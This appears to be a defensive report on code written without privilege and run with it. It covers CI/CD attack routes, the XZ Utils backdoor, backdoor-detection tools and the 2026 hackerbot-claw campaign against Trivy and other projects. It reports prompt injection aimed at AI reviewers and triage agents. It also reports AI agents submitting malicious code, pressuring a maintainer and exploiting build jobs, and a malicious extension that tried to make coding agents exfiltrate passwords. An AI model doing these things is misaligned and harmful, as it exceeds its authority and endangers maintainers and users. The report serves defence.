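# Code written without privilege and later run with it: how the crossing happens and what review makes it safe

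## How code written without privilege comes to be run with it

Most software projects separate the right to write code from the right to release it. Many people, and now many AI agents, can propose changes, but far fewer people and programs can publish a new version or alter a live service. This separation has an inherent gap, because code does nothing until a program runs it, and that program often has rights the writer lacked.

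An *artifact* is anything that one party writes and another party's program later uses, such as source code, a build script, a settings file or a finished package. *Privilege* is the set of rights a program has while it runs, such as the right to read passwords or publish a release. The *crossing* happens when a program runs an artifact whose writer has fewer rights than the program. Gazzillo (2026) describes the general pattern in *Defining Software Development Pipeline Code Attacks*. Anyone who can change the code that a project's build machine runs gets indirect access to everything the developers have supplied to that machine, including source code, credentials and the finished software. An attacker therefore doesn't need direct access to the machine.

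An AI coding agent is a language model that reads a project, edits its files and runs tools over many steps. Developers can prevent such an agent from deploying software. For example, the cloud version of Copilot, the agent of the code-hosting site GitHub, can push work only to its own branches (separate lines of development), and the project's protections and required checks still apply to that work, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. But code written by an agent under such limits may still end up running on a machine that can deploy software.

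### A calendar library and its release key

In an invented example, the maintainers of a small library that reads calendar files (the people with the right to accept changes and release new versions) let an AI agent edit files in a copy of the project. The agent has no passwords and can do nothing else, including publish. A maintainer asks it to fix an error with time zones. The agent corrects the code and also changes a test script, a short program that checks whether dates come out right.

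The agent then opens a *pull request*, a proposal to change the project's code that someone with rights must accept. On GitHub, a pull request collects the changed lines, the discussion of them and the results of any automated checks, according to the site's *About pull requests* page. A maintainer who accepts the proposal *merges* it into the project's main copy.

The checks come from the *build system*, the automation that tests, packages and releases the project (also called CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery). When somebody opens or merges a pull request, the build system starts a machine, copies the project's files onto it and runs a list of commands from a settings file. In the calendar project, one of those commands runs the test script. Testing executes code that somebody wrote, just as building does. *Deploying Code*, a 2020 book chapter by Spradlin, Lodato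 and other Google engineers, treats a test as a special case of a build, one whose output is usually "pass" or "fail" instead of a program.

To publish a new version, the build system needs a release key, a string of characters that proves to a download site that the version comes from the project. Such keys and passwords are called *secrets*. A job on GitHub's build service can read a secret only if the job's settings explicitly include it, according to GitHub's *Secrets*, so whether the key is exposed depends on how the maintainers wrote the job. Years ago, the calendar library's maintainers wrote a single job that loads the key, runs the tests and then, if the change is already merged, publishes a release. The key is therefore on the machine while the test script runs, and any code in the script can read it or alter the files that the job is about to publish. NSA and CISA's *Defending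 Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* (2023), guidance from two US security agencies, describes build systems as attractive targets for attackers.

### Three routes to a privileged run

A maintainer may merge the change after reading the pull request, finding the time-zone fix sound and glancing at the test script. The script is then part of the project, and every later build runs it with whatever rights the build has. The human decision can come some time before the merge. GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request* describes an option that merges a change automatically once it meets all the requirements, so the last person to consider it may have approved it the day before.

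Automation may also run the script before anyone has decided whether to merge it. Maintainers like to see test results before they merge, so the build system has to run the proposed code first. MITRE's *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* (2025), an entry in the US non-profit research organisation's catalogue of attack techniques, distinguishes changes to the build's settings file from changes to the scripts and tests which that file calls. The calendar agent edited a script, and Gazzillo points out that requiring people to check changes to the settings file does not prevent that. MITRE advises against running unreviewed code where possible, and otherwise recommends running it on isolated machines without access to secrets.

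GitHub applies a version of this caution to its own agent, Copilot. It treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so build jobs on the agent's pull requests wait for a person to approve them. Because the wait slows work down, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that removes it. GitHub warns in its documentation that this setting may let unreviewed code by Copilot gain write access to the project or reach its secrets. For Dependabot, a program that proposes updates to the outside packages a project uses, GitHub instead restricts what one kind of job triggered by the proposals can reach. The job can run early because it gets read-only access and no secrets, which limits what the proposed code could steal.

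In the remaining route, a maintainer runs the code on their own machine, without a merge or a build service. Suppose the agent works in a folder on a maintainer's laptop, and the maintainer runs the tests there to see whether the fix works. The script now has the maintainer's rights, which may extend to email, other projects and the release key. Code editors and similar tools also read settings from project folders and act on them, sometimes without being asked. GitHub limits its command-line agent to the current folder and makes it ask permission before it acts. Such a limit, or a stricter *sandbox* that restricts which files, networks and programs an agent can reach, applies only to the agent, not to other programs that later open the folder. Builds on private machines are not new. Gazzillo counts Make, a build tool from the 1970s, as a pipeline like any other, and whoever builds a project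 from source runs its build scripts.

### Biba, Hardy and Thompson

Researchers had identified most of the problems with this practice by 1988. In *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, Kenneth Biba examined who may alter information that others depend on. Earlier work on military computer security had dealt with who may read information. One of his examples is a routing subroutine in a shared library. Everyone should be able to use it, but if a critical logistics program also uses it, anyone who can alter the subroutine can sabotage the logistics.

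His *strict integrity policy* gives every running program *s* and every file or other store of information *o* an integrity level, il(*s*) or il(*o*), and imposes three rules:

- *s* may read *o* only if il(*s*) ≤ il(*o*);
- *s* may modify *o* only if il(*o*) ≤ il(*s*);
- *s*₁ may call on *s*₂ for a service only if il(*s*₂) ≤ il(*s*₁).

Running a file counts as reading it, because a program gets its instructions by reading them. The first two rules together imply that information never moves to a higher integrity level. If *s* reads *o*₁ and then writes *o*₂, then il(*o*₂) ≤ il(*s*) ≤ il(*o*₁), and the same holds at each further step in a chain of programs and files.

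The calendar project breaks the rule on reading. Its build system has a high level because of the release key, but it runs the agent's script, which has a low level. To comply, the project would have to refuse to run anything from less trusted writers, and the MITRE report of 1977 acknowledges that the strict policy makes many objects inaccessible to a program. Modern practice avoids this restriction through *review*, which here means any check, by a person or a program, that decides whether an artifact may cross. In Biba's terms, the reviewer raises the script's level, but the strict policy has no procedure for doing so. People assign the levels from outside the policy, and its guarantee depends on how well they do so.

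Biba also described two looser policies that resemble what build systems do now. Under the *low-water mark* policy, a program may read anything, but its own level drops to that of the lowest thing it has read. A build job that gives up access to its secrets to run a stranger's code behaves much like this. Under the *ring* policy, levels stay fixed and a program may read anything, but it is expected to check its own inputs. The calendar library's single job works like the ring policy, except that nobody wrote the checks.

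In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its compiler, which turned source code into runnable programs, had a licence to write in its own directory so that it could record statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler's licence covered that file.

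Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler ran with authority "stemming from two sources", the user and the licence, and could not keep them apart. The code was correct until its programmers added the licence. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A user who wanted output in the billing file would have had to hand over a permission for that file. The calendar project's build system is a deputy of the same kind, because it uses one set of rights to test changes for whoever proposed them and to make releases for the maintainers. But Tymshare's user supplied a file name, whereas the agent supplies code, which can use any right available to it. Hardy mentions this as the companion problem, the Trojan horse. Capabilities would help the calendar project only if the tests ran without the key.

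Reading source code is not enough to establish that a program is safe, as Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, argued in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He described a doctored compiler that put a *backdoor*, a deliberate way in that the owner had not granted, into Unix's login program. The compiler also doctored every new copy of itself, even when the source code for the new copy was clean. Somebody who read the source of both programs would find nothing wrong with either. Thompson concluded that you cannot trust code you did not totally create yourself, but nobody can follow that rule in practice. A narrower and more usable lesson is that the text a reviewer reads and the program that runs are different artifacts, so something has to establish that the program matches the source.

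### The argument for review

People who rely on review to make crossings safe are relying, usually without spelling it out, on four premises:

1. Every artifact passes review before a privileged program runs it.
2. What the reviewer examined is what runs.
3. The reviewer can recognise harm.
4. The reviewer is independent of the writer.

If all four held without exception, no harmful artifact would run with privilege. In practice each holds to a degree.

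The first depends partly on discipline. Spradlin and colleagues insist on mandatory review, since an attacker who can opt out of it will. They also note that engineers who know better than to build a production program from unreviewed source may change a service's settings without hesitation. "Every artifact" has to include settings, scripts and tests, and the premise is likely to fail there. It is false from the start where a build system tests a proposal before anyone has looked at it, or where a maintainer tries it out on a laptop.

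Some platforms enforce part of the second premise. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), an approval from either a person or Copilot lapses when new changes arrive. This rule covers proposals that change after review, but not packages that differ from their public source or anything a script fetches when it runs. Release rules that require evidence of how a program was produced, such as Google's deployment checks, also address this premise.

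On recognising harm, Spradlin and colleagues expect the reviewer to understand the details of a change and its implications for the system, or to ask about them. They write that review can otherwise turn into rubber-stamping. The maintainer who studied the time-zone fix and glanced at the test script has nominally satisfied the first premise, but probably not the third.

Independent review has become harder to define because, with agents, it is less clear who the author is. Google requires approval from at least one engineer other than the author for most of its code. When a person asks Copilot for a change and then approves the pull request, GitHub does not count that approval towards the required number, presumably because the person is partly the author. By default, Copilot's code-review tool reviews the agent's work before the agent finishes a pull request. Since September 2026, administrators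 have also been able to let that tool supply a required approval, though GitHub leaves this off by default and lets them limit it to certain files. Two models with similar training may well overlook the same things, so experiments are needed to find out how much independence such an approval adds.

The premises also need different kinds of evidence. A project can enforce by rule that everything passes review and that the reviewed version is the one that runs, and it can check both in its logs. How well a reviewer recognises harm has to be measured as a rate, the share of real flaws that the reviewer finds.

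### Mistakes, planted instructions and intent

The same edit to the test script can have different causes. One is a mistake by the agent. For example, it might add a line that prints the job's settings for debugging, which puts the release key in a public log. GitHub lists hard-coded secrets and insecure dependencies among the problems its agent's code can introduce. Nobody has tried to hide such a flaw, and Spradlin and colleagues expect review and automated tests together to make mistakes much rarer.

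An agent can also do harm on a stranger's behalf. Agents read bug reports, web pages and other people's code, and somebody can plant instructions there for them to follow, a technique known as *prompt injection*. The agent is then a confused deputy itself, because it uses the maintainer's edit permission to carry out a stranger's instructions. Under Biba's rule, the violation occurs when the agent reads something of lower integrity than itself, before it writes any code. A reviewer faces much the same problem as with a hostile outsider, but may read the pull request less critically because it comes from the project's own agent.

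The agent may also intend the harm, in the sense that it pursues its task by means its owner never authorised. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* records that an agent under test there proposed malicious code to a real open-source project in July 2026. Intent most weakens the premise about recognising harm, because a deliberate writer, unlike a careless one, can look for the change that a particular reviewer is least likely to question. Spradlin and colleagues therefore claim less for review against malice than against accidents. They say it makes an attack harder and detection more likely but does not protect against collusion. They had human insiders in mind, but a reviewing model that shared the writing model's aims would amount to collusion even if the two never communicated.

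## XZ Utils, 2024: a release that differed from the source people could read

At XZ Utils, a small open-source project for compressing files, someone who wrote code for the project also became a reviewer, and so didn't need to collude with anyone to get code approved. In early 2024 this contributor, who used the name Jia Tan and was by then one of the project's two maintainers, published two releases that contained a backdoor. According to *Half a Second*, a book about the case (Mastronardi, 2026), nobody has identified the person or group behind the name.

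### A compression library inside the login server

XZ Utils compresses and decompresses files. Nearly every Linux distribution (an operating system assembled from many packages, such as Debian or Fedora) includes it, according to Red Hat's *Urgent security alert Fedora 41 and Rawhide users* (2024). *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use XZ Utils. The project includes a library called liblzma, which other programs load and run as part of themselves.

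The attacker targeted OpenSSH, whose server program, sshd, lets people log in to a machine remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma, but Debian and several other distributions modify sshd to notify systemd, the program that starts and stops services. The systemd library they add for this loads liblzma. Freund (2024) traced this chain in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the message that made the attack public. On those systems, code from a volunteer compression project ran inside the program that controls who may log in, with all of that program's rights. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS leave sshd unmodified, so the chain did not exist there.

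### How Jia Tan came to make the releases

Lasse Collin had maintained the project for more than a decade, largely alone. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates Jia Tan's first contribution, a harmless settings file for text editors, to 29 October 2021. More harmless changes followed, and Collin merged the first of them in February 2022.

That spring, two other correspondents began complaining on the project's mailing list that contributions were waiting too long and that the project needed a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that this was an "unpaid hobby project". He added that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Cox thinks the complainers were probably invented to get Jia Tan that role, since their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet. An AI agent put similar pressure on another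 maintainer in July 2026.

By the end of December 2022, Jia Tan could merge changes directly. Cox dates Jia Tan's first release to March 2023, while *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) puts it three months earlier. Also in March 2023, Jia Tan arranged to receive the reports on xz from Google's automated bug-finding service. In January 2024, they moved the project's website to a page they controlled.

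Most of the work in between was useful. Przymus and Durieux classified every line that Jia Tan changed and found more documentation and translation than program code. Jia Tan also answered users' questions and reviewed other people's changes competently. Only eight commits (recorded changes to the project's files) contained malicious material. Przymus and Durieux conclude that such a record is very hard to distinguish from an enthusiastic volunteer's, and they expect language models to make one easier to build. A project that judged newcomers by their past contributions would have rated Jia Tan highly.

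### Two releases and a benchmark

Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 of xz on 24 February 2024 and version 5.6.1 on 9 March. Many distributions build xz from a release package, an archive of source files that a maintainer prepares for each version, rather than from the public repository. The packages for these two versions contained build material that was absent from the public source. *xz backdoor* (Collin, writing as Larhzu, 2024) confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both packages. Other parts of the backdoor were in the public repository but were harmless without the extra material.

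With that material present, the build produced a version of liblzma that let the attacker run commands on a server without logging in. Red Hat's record of the flaw, *CVE-2024-3094*, rates its severity 10 out of 10. Debian added 5.6.0 to its development version within two days and moved it to the next stage, testing, on 5 March. Fedora also added it to its development version. Jia Tan wrote to a Fedora developer to get the new version into the next release, and in late March Debian received messages from previously unknown addresses urging it to take 5.6.1.

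Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor on 28 March. He described how in a comment under *A backdoor in xz* (2024) on the Linux news site LWN. He was running small benchmarks and wanted the machine to be otherwise idle, but sshd was using a surprising amount of processor time on login attempts that failed immediately because the usernames were wrong. A profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, pointed to liblzma. He then remembered an odd warning from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier, after some package updates. The discovery "really required a lot of coincidences", he wrote. Retellings, including Mastronardi's, differ slightly in saying that he noticed a slow login.

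Freund timed the logins only afterwards. The backdoor lengthened a failed attempt from about 0.3 seconds to 0.8 seconds. He had first suspected Debian's own package, and he warned Debian privately before he published his findings on 29 March. He thought the committer was probably directly involved, rather than that somebody had broken into the committer's computer, because the committer had been discussing supposed fixes for the errors the backdoor caused on several mailing lists.

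Debian went back to an older version the same day Freund warned it. CISA's *Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094* (2024) advised everyone to downgrade, for example to 5.4.6. That version also came from the period when Jia Tan made the releases, so it was safe only if nothing harmful had been added earlier. Collin had to check nearly three years of commits, and he published clean releases on 29 May.

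The backdoor seems to have done little damage. The two versions had mostly reached pre-release systems, no version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux contained them, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. On 5 March, systemd's developers had merged a change that removed their library's link to liblzma, as part of an effort to reduce what the library loads. Cox thinks this change would have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it.

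### Open source, and still unreviewed

The second premise of the argument for review, that the code reviewed is the code that runs, failed most clearly. Someone checking xz would normally read the repository, but distributions built from the release package. Comparing the two would have revealed the extra material, but a difference would not have seemed alarming, because the tools that prepare release packages normally add files to make building easier.

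Java projects have similar gaps. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (2026) compared the source files distributed with 28 packages against the matching repositories and found that 23 packages had at least one file missing from the repository. The sample is small and may not be typical, but a rule that rejected any package with files missing from the repository would probably reject many legitimate ones.

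The release process also lacked independent review, because Jia Tan could write a change, merge it, build the release and sign it. The signatures were genuine, but checking them would have shown only that a maintainer had made the package. So no one except its author reviewed the extra build material before it crossed into privileged use, first on the distributions' build machines and then inside sshd. Debian halted its builds on 30 March to rebuild its build machines, apparently in case the malicious code had escaped onto them.

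It's harder to say how badly the premise about recognising harm failed. Part of the backdoor was in the public repository for weeks and no reader seems to have objected, but there is no sign that anyone studied those commits closely before Freund discovered the backdoor.

Some distributions responded by making their packages match the source in the repository. Arch Linux began building xz from the repository on 28 March. Reproducible builds go further by letting several parties confirm that a program matches its source. Neither measure would stop a maintainer who put the whole backdoor in the public source and approved it.

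### Testing what the program does

Freund found the backdoor by noticing that a program behaved oddly and tracing the cause. Researchers have tried to automate something similar with *fuzzing*, which tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of slightly altered inputs. Fuzzing tools normally look for crashes, which a well-made backdoor doesn't cause.

*ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) gave a fuzzer another signal to look for. One of its examples is sudo, a Unix tool that runs a command with another user's rights if the password is right. Every wrong password should produce the same error message, so if one causes the command to run, the program probably contains a backdoor. ROSA doesn't need to be given the secret password, because modern fuzzers are good at finding fixed values that a program compares its input with. It found all 17 backdoors in a benchmark, in an hour and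 a half on average, but a person had to check about seven suspicious behaviours per fuzzing campaign. That is too slow and raises too many alarms for a build system that runs on every change.

Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli designed their next tool, Lily, for that setting (*Not In My Git Yard*, 2026). Lily compares two versions of a program, either those before and after a commit or an old release and a new one. It observes *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. For each input, Lily records a profile, the set of types of system call the program made. It does not record the order, number or contents of the calls.

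Lily first runs the new version on inputs saved from the fuzzing of earlier versions. The resulting profiles form a baseline *B* of normal behaviour. It then fuzzes the new version for ten minutes. Write *P*new(*x*) for the profile of the new version on input *x*, and *P*old(*x*) for that of the old version. Lily reports *x* as suspicious only if both conditions hold:

- *P*new(*x*) is not in *B*, so the behaviour is unusual for the new version;
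- *P*old(*x*) ≠ *P*new(*x*), so the old version did not behave this way on the same input.

The baseline comes from the new version because a legitimate change may add system calls. If a developer makes a program write a log file on every run, those writes appear throughout the baseline and raise no alarm. The second condition excludes rare behaviour that the old version already had. When both conditions hold, Lily looks for the changed lines that the input reached and those that led to the unusual calls, and reports them for a person to read.

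In 2011 attackers replaced a release of the file server vsFTPd with one that allowed remote control of the machine when a username contained a certain pair of characters. The altered release differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines in five files. Lily's report narrowed these to seven lines in one file. A reviewer still makes the decision but doesn't have to guess where to look. At release time the tool also runs whatever the package builds, including anything that was never in the repository.

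### Lily's results

Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 open-source programs, each with one backdoor. Three of the backdoors came from real attacks, on vsFTPd, the file server ProFTPD and the programming language PHP. The other ten were synthetic and came from the team's earlier benchmark. The team made 13 backdoored commits and 50 backdoored releases, and ran Lily 20 times on each because fuzzing is partly random. Lily caught the backdoor in 233 of 260 commit runs (90%) and 828 of 1,000 release runs (83%).

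Lily detected each of the 63 at least once in its 20 runs. That is less reassuring than it sounds, since a project would normally run the tool once per change. The averages also hide a split between programs:

| Program | Backdoored commits: runs that caught it | Backdoored releases: runs that caught it | Clean releases: runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| libpng (images) | 16 of 20 | 31 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
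| libsndfile (sound files) | 13 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| ProFTPD (file server) | 14 of 20 | 34 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| The other ten | 190 of 200 | 731 of 760 | 2 of 760 |

Lily caught about 96% of release backdoors in ten programs and about 40% in the other three. Kokkonis and colleagues attribute the weak results to old *harnesses*, the small programs that connect a fuzzer to the code under test and determine which parts of it the fuzzer can reach. This is plausible because detection in those three programs was better in the commit tests, which used more mature harnesses. Extending runs to up to an hour raised detection only slightly.

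To measure false alarms, they ran Lily 20 times on each of 432 clean commits and 50 clean releases. It wrongly blocked 17 of 8,640 commit runs (0.2%) and 43 of 1,000 release runs (4.3%). Twelve of the 17 came from PHP commits that merged very large amounts of code. Forty of the 43 came from libsndfile, because two of its four clean releases set off an alarm every time. Lily therefore raised false alarms on clean libsndfile releases more often than it caught the backdoor in the altered ones, so an alarm there would be weak evidence of a backdoor until somebody had read the lines.

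Both conditions are needed to keep false alarms this low. When Lily reported everything new, it raised false alarms in 10% of commit runs and 58% of release runs, compared with 14% and 20% when it reported everything unusual.

Backdoors are so rare that even a false-alarm rate of 0.2% could produce many more false alarms than real detections. If one commit in 10,000 contained a backdoor (an invented figure, and perhaps a high one), Lily would raise about 22 false alarms for each real detection. A maintainer could tolerate that because the reports are short. PHP releases differed by more than two million lines on average, but the average report was 11 lines long, and no program's average exceeded 12. After twenty false alarms, though, a maintainer might read the next report less carefully, and the experiment couldn't test for this because it included no maintainers.

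### What behavioural tests miss

XZ Utils was not among the 13 programs, and Kokkonis and colleagues don't list it among the incidents Lily would have prevented. Lily would probably have missed the backdoor. It responded only to the holder of a particular private key, and a fuzzer has practically no chance of producing an input that passes such a check. It also became active only inside sshd, so tests of the compression library alone would not have triggered it. Lily also would not have detected the clue that Freund noticed, because its profiles don't record a program's processor use.

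A more general limit is that fuzzing tests only the code it reaches. Across 337 commits that changed code, the fuzzer reached on average about 32% of the changed lines it could in principle have covered. Kokkonis and colleagues reply that an attacker who makes code hard to reach takes a risk, because projects produce coverage reports and an untested patch may attract attention. At 32% coverage, untested code is too common for that risk to be much of a deterrent. They also found that modern harnesses typically cover such commits almost completely. If projects keep their harnesses up to that standard, an unreached section would look more suspicious.

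Lily would miss a backdoor that always produced a profile already in the baseline. Kokkonis and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, though they think it hard to achieve. Several of their test backdoors used only types of system call that the program already made, and Lily still detected them because the combinations were unusual. Lily also misses any backdoor that was present before a project adopted it, since it reports only changes. For those, they recommend a one-off audit with ROSA.

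Misleading inputs can corrupt the baseline. When the researchers added 100 of them to the saved collection, detection fell to 54% of commit runs and 46% of release runs. A stricter mode, which discards any saved input on which the two versions behave differently, brought detection back to 90% and 84%. It also raised false alarms to 18% of release runs, so the researchers suggest using it for occasional spot checks.

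It also matters who runs the test, because in many projects a core maintainer can skip the automated checks, and the XZ Utils attacker was a core maintainer. Kokkonis and colleagues propose that the site hosting the code run Lily as an independent service and notify everyone involved. A distribution that tests releases before accepting them would be similarly independent, and it would be testing the package its users will install.

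Reviewers can also examine the compiled program itself. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for comparing two compiled versions of a program. A language model describes each changed function and scores how sensitive its behaviour is, then assesses whether the highest-scoring changes look malicious. In a test on XZ Utils, the method gave the backdoor's functions high scores. It didn't require a secret key, because the model read the code without triggering the backdoor. However, the attack was already famous, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of it.

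On a benchmark of six other projects with three kinds of inserted malware, the method had a recall of 0.64, so it missed about a third of the malicious updates. Its precision was 0.98, partly because three quarters of the updates in the benchmark were malicious. That works out to about four false alarms among the 98 clean updates. At that rate, a distribution that checked a thousand clean updates would have about 40 false alarms to investigate.

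## Trivy and Cline, 2026: build systems that run material before anyone reviews it

Lily and similar tools check a change before a project accepts it, but a build job may already have run the change by then. Lily itself has to run proposed code to test it. Running code this early is fairly safe if the job has no secrets and can't alter anything that a more privileged program will use. In February 2026, attackers found several well-known projects that didn't meet those conditions, including the security scanner Trivy and the AI coding agent Cline.

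### Two triggers with different rights

GitHub's build service starts a job when a particular event, called a *trigger*, occurs. Two triggers respond to a new pull request but give the job very different rights, as GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains. Under the ordinary trigger, *pull_request*, the job follows the settings file in the pull request. If the pull request comes from a *fork*, a copy of the project under somebody else's account, a stranger decides what the job does. GitHub therefore gives such a job read-only access to the project and withholds the project's secrets.

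The second trigger, *pull_request_target*, takes both the settings file and the code from the project's main copy. Since the project has already accepted all the code that runs, GitHub lets the job use secrets and change the project. Maintainers use this trigger to label and sort proposals or to post check results.

This arrangement stops being safe when the privileged job fetches the proposal's files and runs something from them. Maintainers usually have an ordinary reason for setting a job up this way, such as wanting to test outside contributions when the tests need packages from a password-protected download site. Fetching the files does no harm, but the next step may run a test script, a build file or an outside package that the stranger chose. GitHub warns that this can happen even without an obvious build step, because settings files can also cause code to run. The stranger's code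 then runs with the project's rights before anyone has accepted the proposal, or perhaps even opened it. Security researchers call this a "pwn request".

### hackerbot-claw

The GitHub account hackerbot-claw, created on 20 February 2026, searched for projects with this weakness and related ones. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic. One of its targets was the monitoring company Datadog. *When an AI agent came knocking*, Datadog's report on the attack by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, counts 16 pull requests, two issues (public reports of a bug or request) and eight comments in the account's activity log. The activity ran from 27 February to 2 March, across nine repositories and six organisations.

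Other counts are lower. InfoQ (2026) reported that StepSecurity, which disclosed the campaign, found seven targeted repositories, with code execution in five. Datadog's total includes a repository where the account only opened issues, which probably explains part of the gap. It's also unclear in some cases whether an attack succeeded. The table combines Datadog's account with two outside analyses, Cohen's *Hackerbot-Claw* (2026) and Robert's *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*.

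| Target | Did the submitted material run? | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy | Yes | Stolen token, deleted releases, harmful editor extension |
| Datadog's infrastructure scanner | Yes, at the second attempt | One new branch with a harmless commit |
| awesome-go, a list of software | Yes | Stolen token with write access; later use unknown |
| akri, a cloud computing project | Yes | No further damage reported |
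| RustPython, a programming language tool | Partly | The attacker's command failed |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Unconfirmed | Pull request closed after five minutes |
| ambient-code's platform | No | An AI reviewer refused planted instructions |

At Datadog, the attacker put a command into the name of a file, and a build job that processed the names of changed files ran it. Datadog has a language model check every pull request for malicious changes. The model flagged the first pull request 33 seconds after it appeared, but the command had already run at 17 seconds. That attempt failed. Eighteen minutes later the account opened another pull request, and this time the command ran successfully within 15 seconds. Datadog merged a fix about 11 hours after the first attempt.

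The model had detected the harm, as the third premise of the argument for review requires, but the first premise failed because the job didn't wait for the verdict. Datadog's automated review was useful for showing the security team what to investigate, but it didn't determine whether the artifact could cross.

Limits on the job's rights kept the damage small. The attacker used the job's write access to add a branch to the repository. Datadog's organisation-wide rules stopped the job from changing the main branch, which requires a pull request, or the labels that mark releases, which have restricted access. The company had also barred build jobs from creating or approving pull requests. Hamsen and colleagues report that no critical secrets were at risk.

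The campaign also tried to manipulate AI agents that worked inside build systems. In ambient-code's repository, it changed the instructions that Claude, acting as a reviewer, reads from the project's files. Cohen reports that Claude identified the attempt within 82 seconds and refused a subtler version 12 minutes later. In another Datadog repository, the account opened two issues containing instructions for a Claude-based agent that assigns issues to teams. The agent ignored the instructions.

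These refusals are encouraging, but a project can't rely on them to stop every attack. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed against Claude Opus 4.6 about 22% of the time, compared with about 41% for the older Sonnet 4.5. More recent models may do better, but an attacker who can open issues for free can try many times. Datadog had also limited what an attacker could gain from a successful injection by giving its triage job no sensitive secrets and no way to put code into the repository.

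### Trivy and the note in its settings

Trivy, which Aqua Security maintains, scans software for known vulnerabilities, and many other projects run it in their own builds. Since October 2025, one of Trivy's build jobs had used the privileged trigger and fetched the files of each pull request. Cohen found that the job used a helper component from those files, so anyone who altered the component in a pull request could run code in the job. The job's settings included an incorrect note that code from pull requests was "never executed".

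The note described how the job worked, but nothing enforced it. A maintainer who checked the settings and trusted the note would have concluded that the job was safe. Finding the mistake would have required tracing where every component came from, which is harder than looking for a line that runs the tests.

The job also had access to a token with rights across Aqua's GitHub organisation. According to BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later*, at least 33 build jobs used that token. A flaw in a job that compared API versions therefore gave the attacker power over Trivy's repository and releases.

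Trivy's lead maintainer reconstructed the events from GitHub's audit logs, and Robert reproduces the timeline. Shortly after midnight UTC on 27 February, an account that GitHub has since deleted opened a pull request and immediately closed it, which was enough to start the vulnerable job. The attacker began using the stolen token about 12 hours later. On 28 February, hackerbot-claw opened its own pull request, and the maintainers think the same actor controlled both accounts. Early on 1 March, a script deleted all the releases from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1. The attacker then renamed the repository and put an empty one in its place. Cohen, writing within days of the attack, dated the deletions to 28 February, but the audit logs are better evidence.

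People installing Trivy from GitHub got an error, and so did build systems that downloaded it for each run. Aqua restored the repository that evening and published a new version. The maintainers found no changes to the source code, but nobody can now independently check the original files of the deleted releases. Robert also notes that the maintainers' check of one download site went back only to December, two months after the flawed job first appeared.

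The attacker also used Aqua's publishing rights to release a malicious version of Trivy's code editor extension. It tried to make AI coding agents on developers' machines collect passwords and send them elsewhere. Robert puts the exposure at about 34 hours. No one has published how many people installed it, and researchers have found no public sign that data was taken by the method they could check.

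### The second attack on Trivy

Aqua replaced its credentials after disclosing the February attack on 1 March, but Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) acknowledges that the company missed some, which let the attacker keep access. On 19 March the attacker published a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. They also changed 76 of the 77 version labels of trivy-action, a component that runs Trivy inside other projects' builds, and all seven labels of a related component.

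A version label on GitHub normally points to one recorded state of the code, but someone with enough rights can move it. Projects that had chosen a version by its label ran the attacker's code the next time they built anything, without changing their own settings. The code looked for passwords and keys on the build machine. A security scanner is a valuable target because it often runs alongside such secrets. Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) reports that a small number of Apache projects used the component in their builds.

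Aqua says it identified and contained the attack in about three hours, but it treats any build that used trivy-action during a window of about 12 hours as possibly compromised. On 22 March the attacker, who still had access, published two more malicious versions and made internal Aqua repositories public. Minimus' *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack* (2026) links the campaign to the 24 March compromise of LiteLLM, a library for connecting to language models, and to the compromise of build components from the security company Checkmarx.

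There are two explanations for how the attacker kept access. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, a record of the vulnerability, explains that Aqua did not revoke all its credentials at once. Over the few days this took, someone with a working old token could have used it to read new ones. BoostSecurity thinks that Aqua most likely never replaced the original token, in which case it would have worked for another 20 days. Either way, repairing the build job did not end the attack, because the credentials it had exposed could be used without the job.

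Aqua's commercial products seem to have been unaffected. Aqua builds them in a separate system with its own secrets, and it adds changes from the open-source project only after a delay and a security review. The malicious release never reached the commercial version. Paying customers presumably also wait longer for improvements because of the delay.

### How autonomous was the account?

The account's description of itself is weak evidence, since anyone can write a profile. Robinson's advisory to open-source projects, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (2026), called the campaign autonomous while it was still under way. Cohen's later reading of the account's public records is more cautious. The account prepared changes and repeated its probes faster than a person could by typing, but somebody had started 10 of the 69 runs of its own automation by hand, and those runs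 fell into four working sessions.

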